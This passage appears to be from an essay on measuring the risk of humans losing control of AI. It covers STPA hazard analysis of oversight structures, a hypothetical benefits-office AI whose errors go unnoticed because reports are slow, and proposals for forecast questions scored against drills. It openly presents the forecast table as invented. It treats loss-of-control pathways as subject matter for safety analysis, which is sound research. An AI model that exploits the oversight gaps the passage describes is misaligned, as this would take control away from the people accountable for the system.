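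In a hypothetical benefits office, the manager can suspend the AI system at any time. The system applies its rules correctly, the software that reports on it works, and the manager reads every report. But the reports arrive monthly, and the system refuses 5,000 claims under a badly drafted rule before the manager finds out. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the parts would miss this, because no part failed.

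STPA looks for such problems in four stages. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, meaning who can instruct whom and what information comes back. Next they examine each control action, such as the manager suspending the system. This action can be unsafe if the manager doesn't take it when needed, takes it when it isn't needed, takes it at the wrong time, or suspends the system for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each of these failures might happen. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

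In STPA, the analysts choose the losses, so they can include loss of control itself. Barrett and colleagues describe one view in the literature that treats loss of control as a harm in its own right, and a more common view that treats it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. They also discuss how control can degrade in stages before people lose it completely, which fits a gradual decline in control better than a list of accidents does. But STPA assigns no probabilities, so it identifies ways to lose control without giving their rates.

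Barrett and colleagues studied a simple structure, in which people control a process that contains AI, and left out interactions between AI agents and layers of management and regulation. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they don't claim that it finds every hazard.

Their argument is convincing against calculating the risk from the failure rates of parts, but less convincing against probabilities in general, because "the report arrives too late" is also an event whose frequency forecasters can estimate. A regulator who can fix only one of two unsafe arrangements has to judge which is more likely to cause a loss. The two approaches could be combined by using STPA to identify the rows of an event table and having forecasters estimate the rates. It is harder to say how far to trust those rates, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss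 of control is.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Forecasters could make more useful estimates if the questions had a defined threshold and a deadline within a few years. "Will people lose control of public benefits to AI?" has neither. A better question would be "How many of these 40 named benefits offices will fail a drill in 2028 that gives them six months to resume deciding claims by hand, with 95% decided correctly?" Here are some invented answers.

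| Share of offices that fail | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 60% | 90% |
| At least 25% | 25% | 70% |
| At least 50% | 5% | 40% |

Each column is an exceedance curve for a loss of control, for one year and one kind of function. It covers small losses as well as large ones, and the drills will show whether A or B was closer. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If 30% of the offices fail, A scores 0.56 on the middle question and B scores 0.09. One result could be luck, but the same pattern over 50 such questions would give a modeller good reason to put more weight on B's estimates.

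Forecasters already make predictions about AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions for that year and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP survey that added a near-term benchmark question and repeated one from 2025, which helps track how the panel's views change.

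Skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over to predicting whether people will keep control of AI. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's study also gave more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their good results on benchmarks support their views on how fast AI is improving, but are only weak evidence for their views on control. Questions about drills, planted errors and override powers would be a more relevant test, but even a forecaster who did very well on them would be extrapolating when estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment.

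Loss of control is hard to observe, so a survey designer might ask a panel of experts to decide later whether it has happened. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's verdict rather than the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was revised after readers pointed out an error involving one question with this "metaprediction" framing. Someone might be 90% sure that ministers will have lost control of the benefits system by 2030 but only 20% sure that a panel will say so. There is much less room for such a gap when the forecast is about whether an office will pass or fail a drill.
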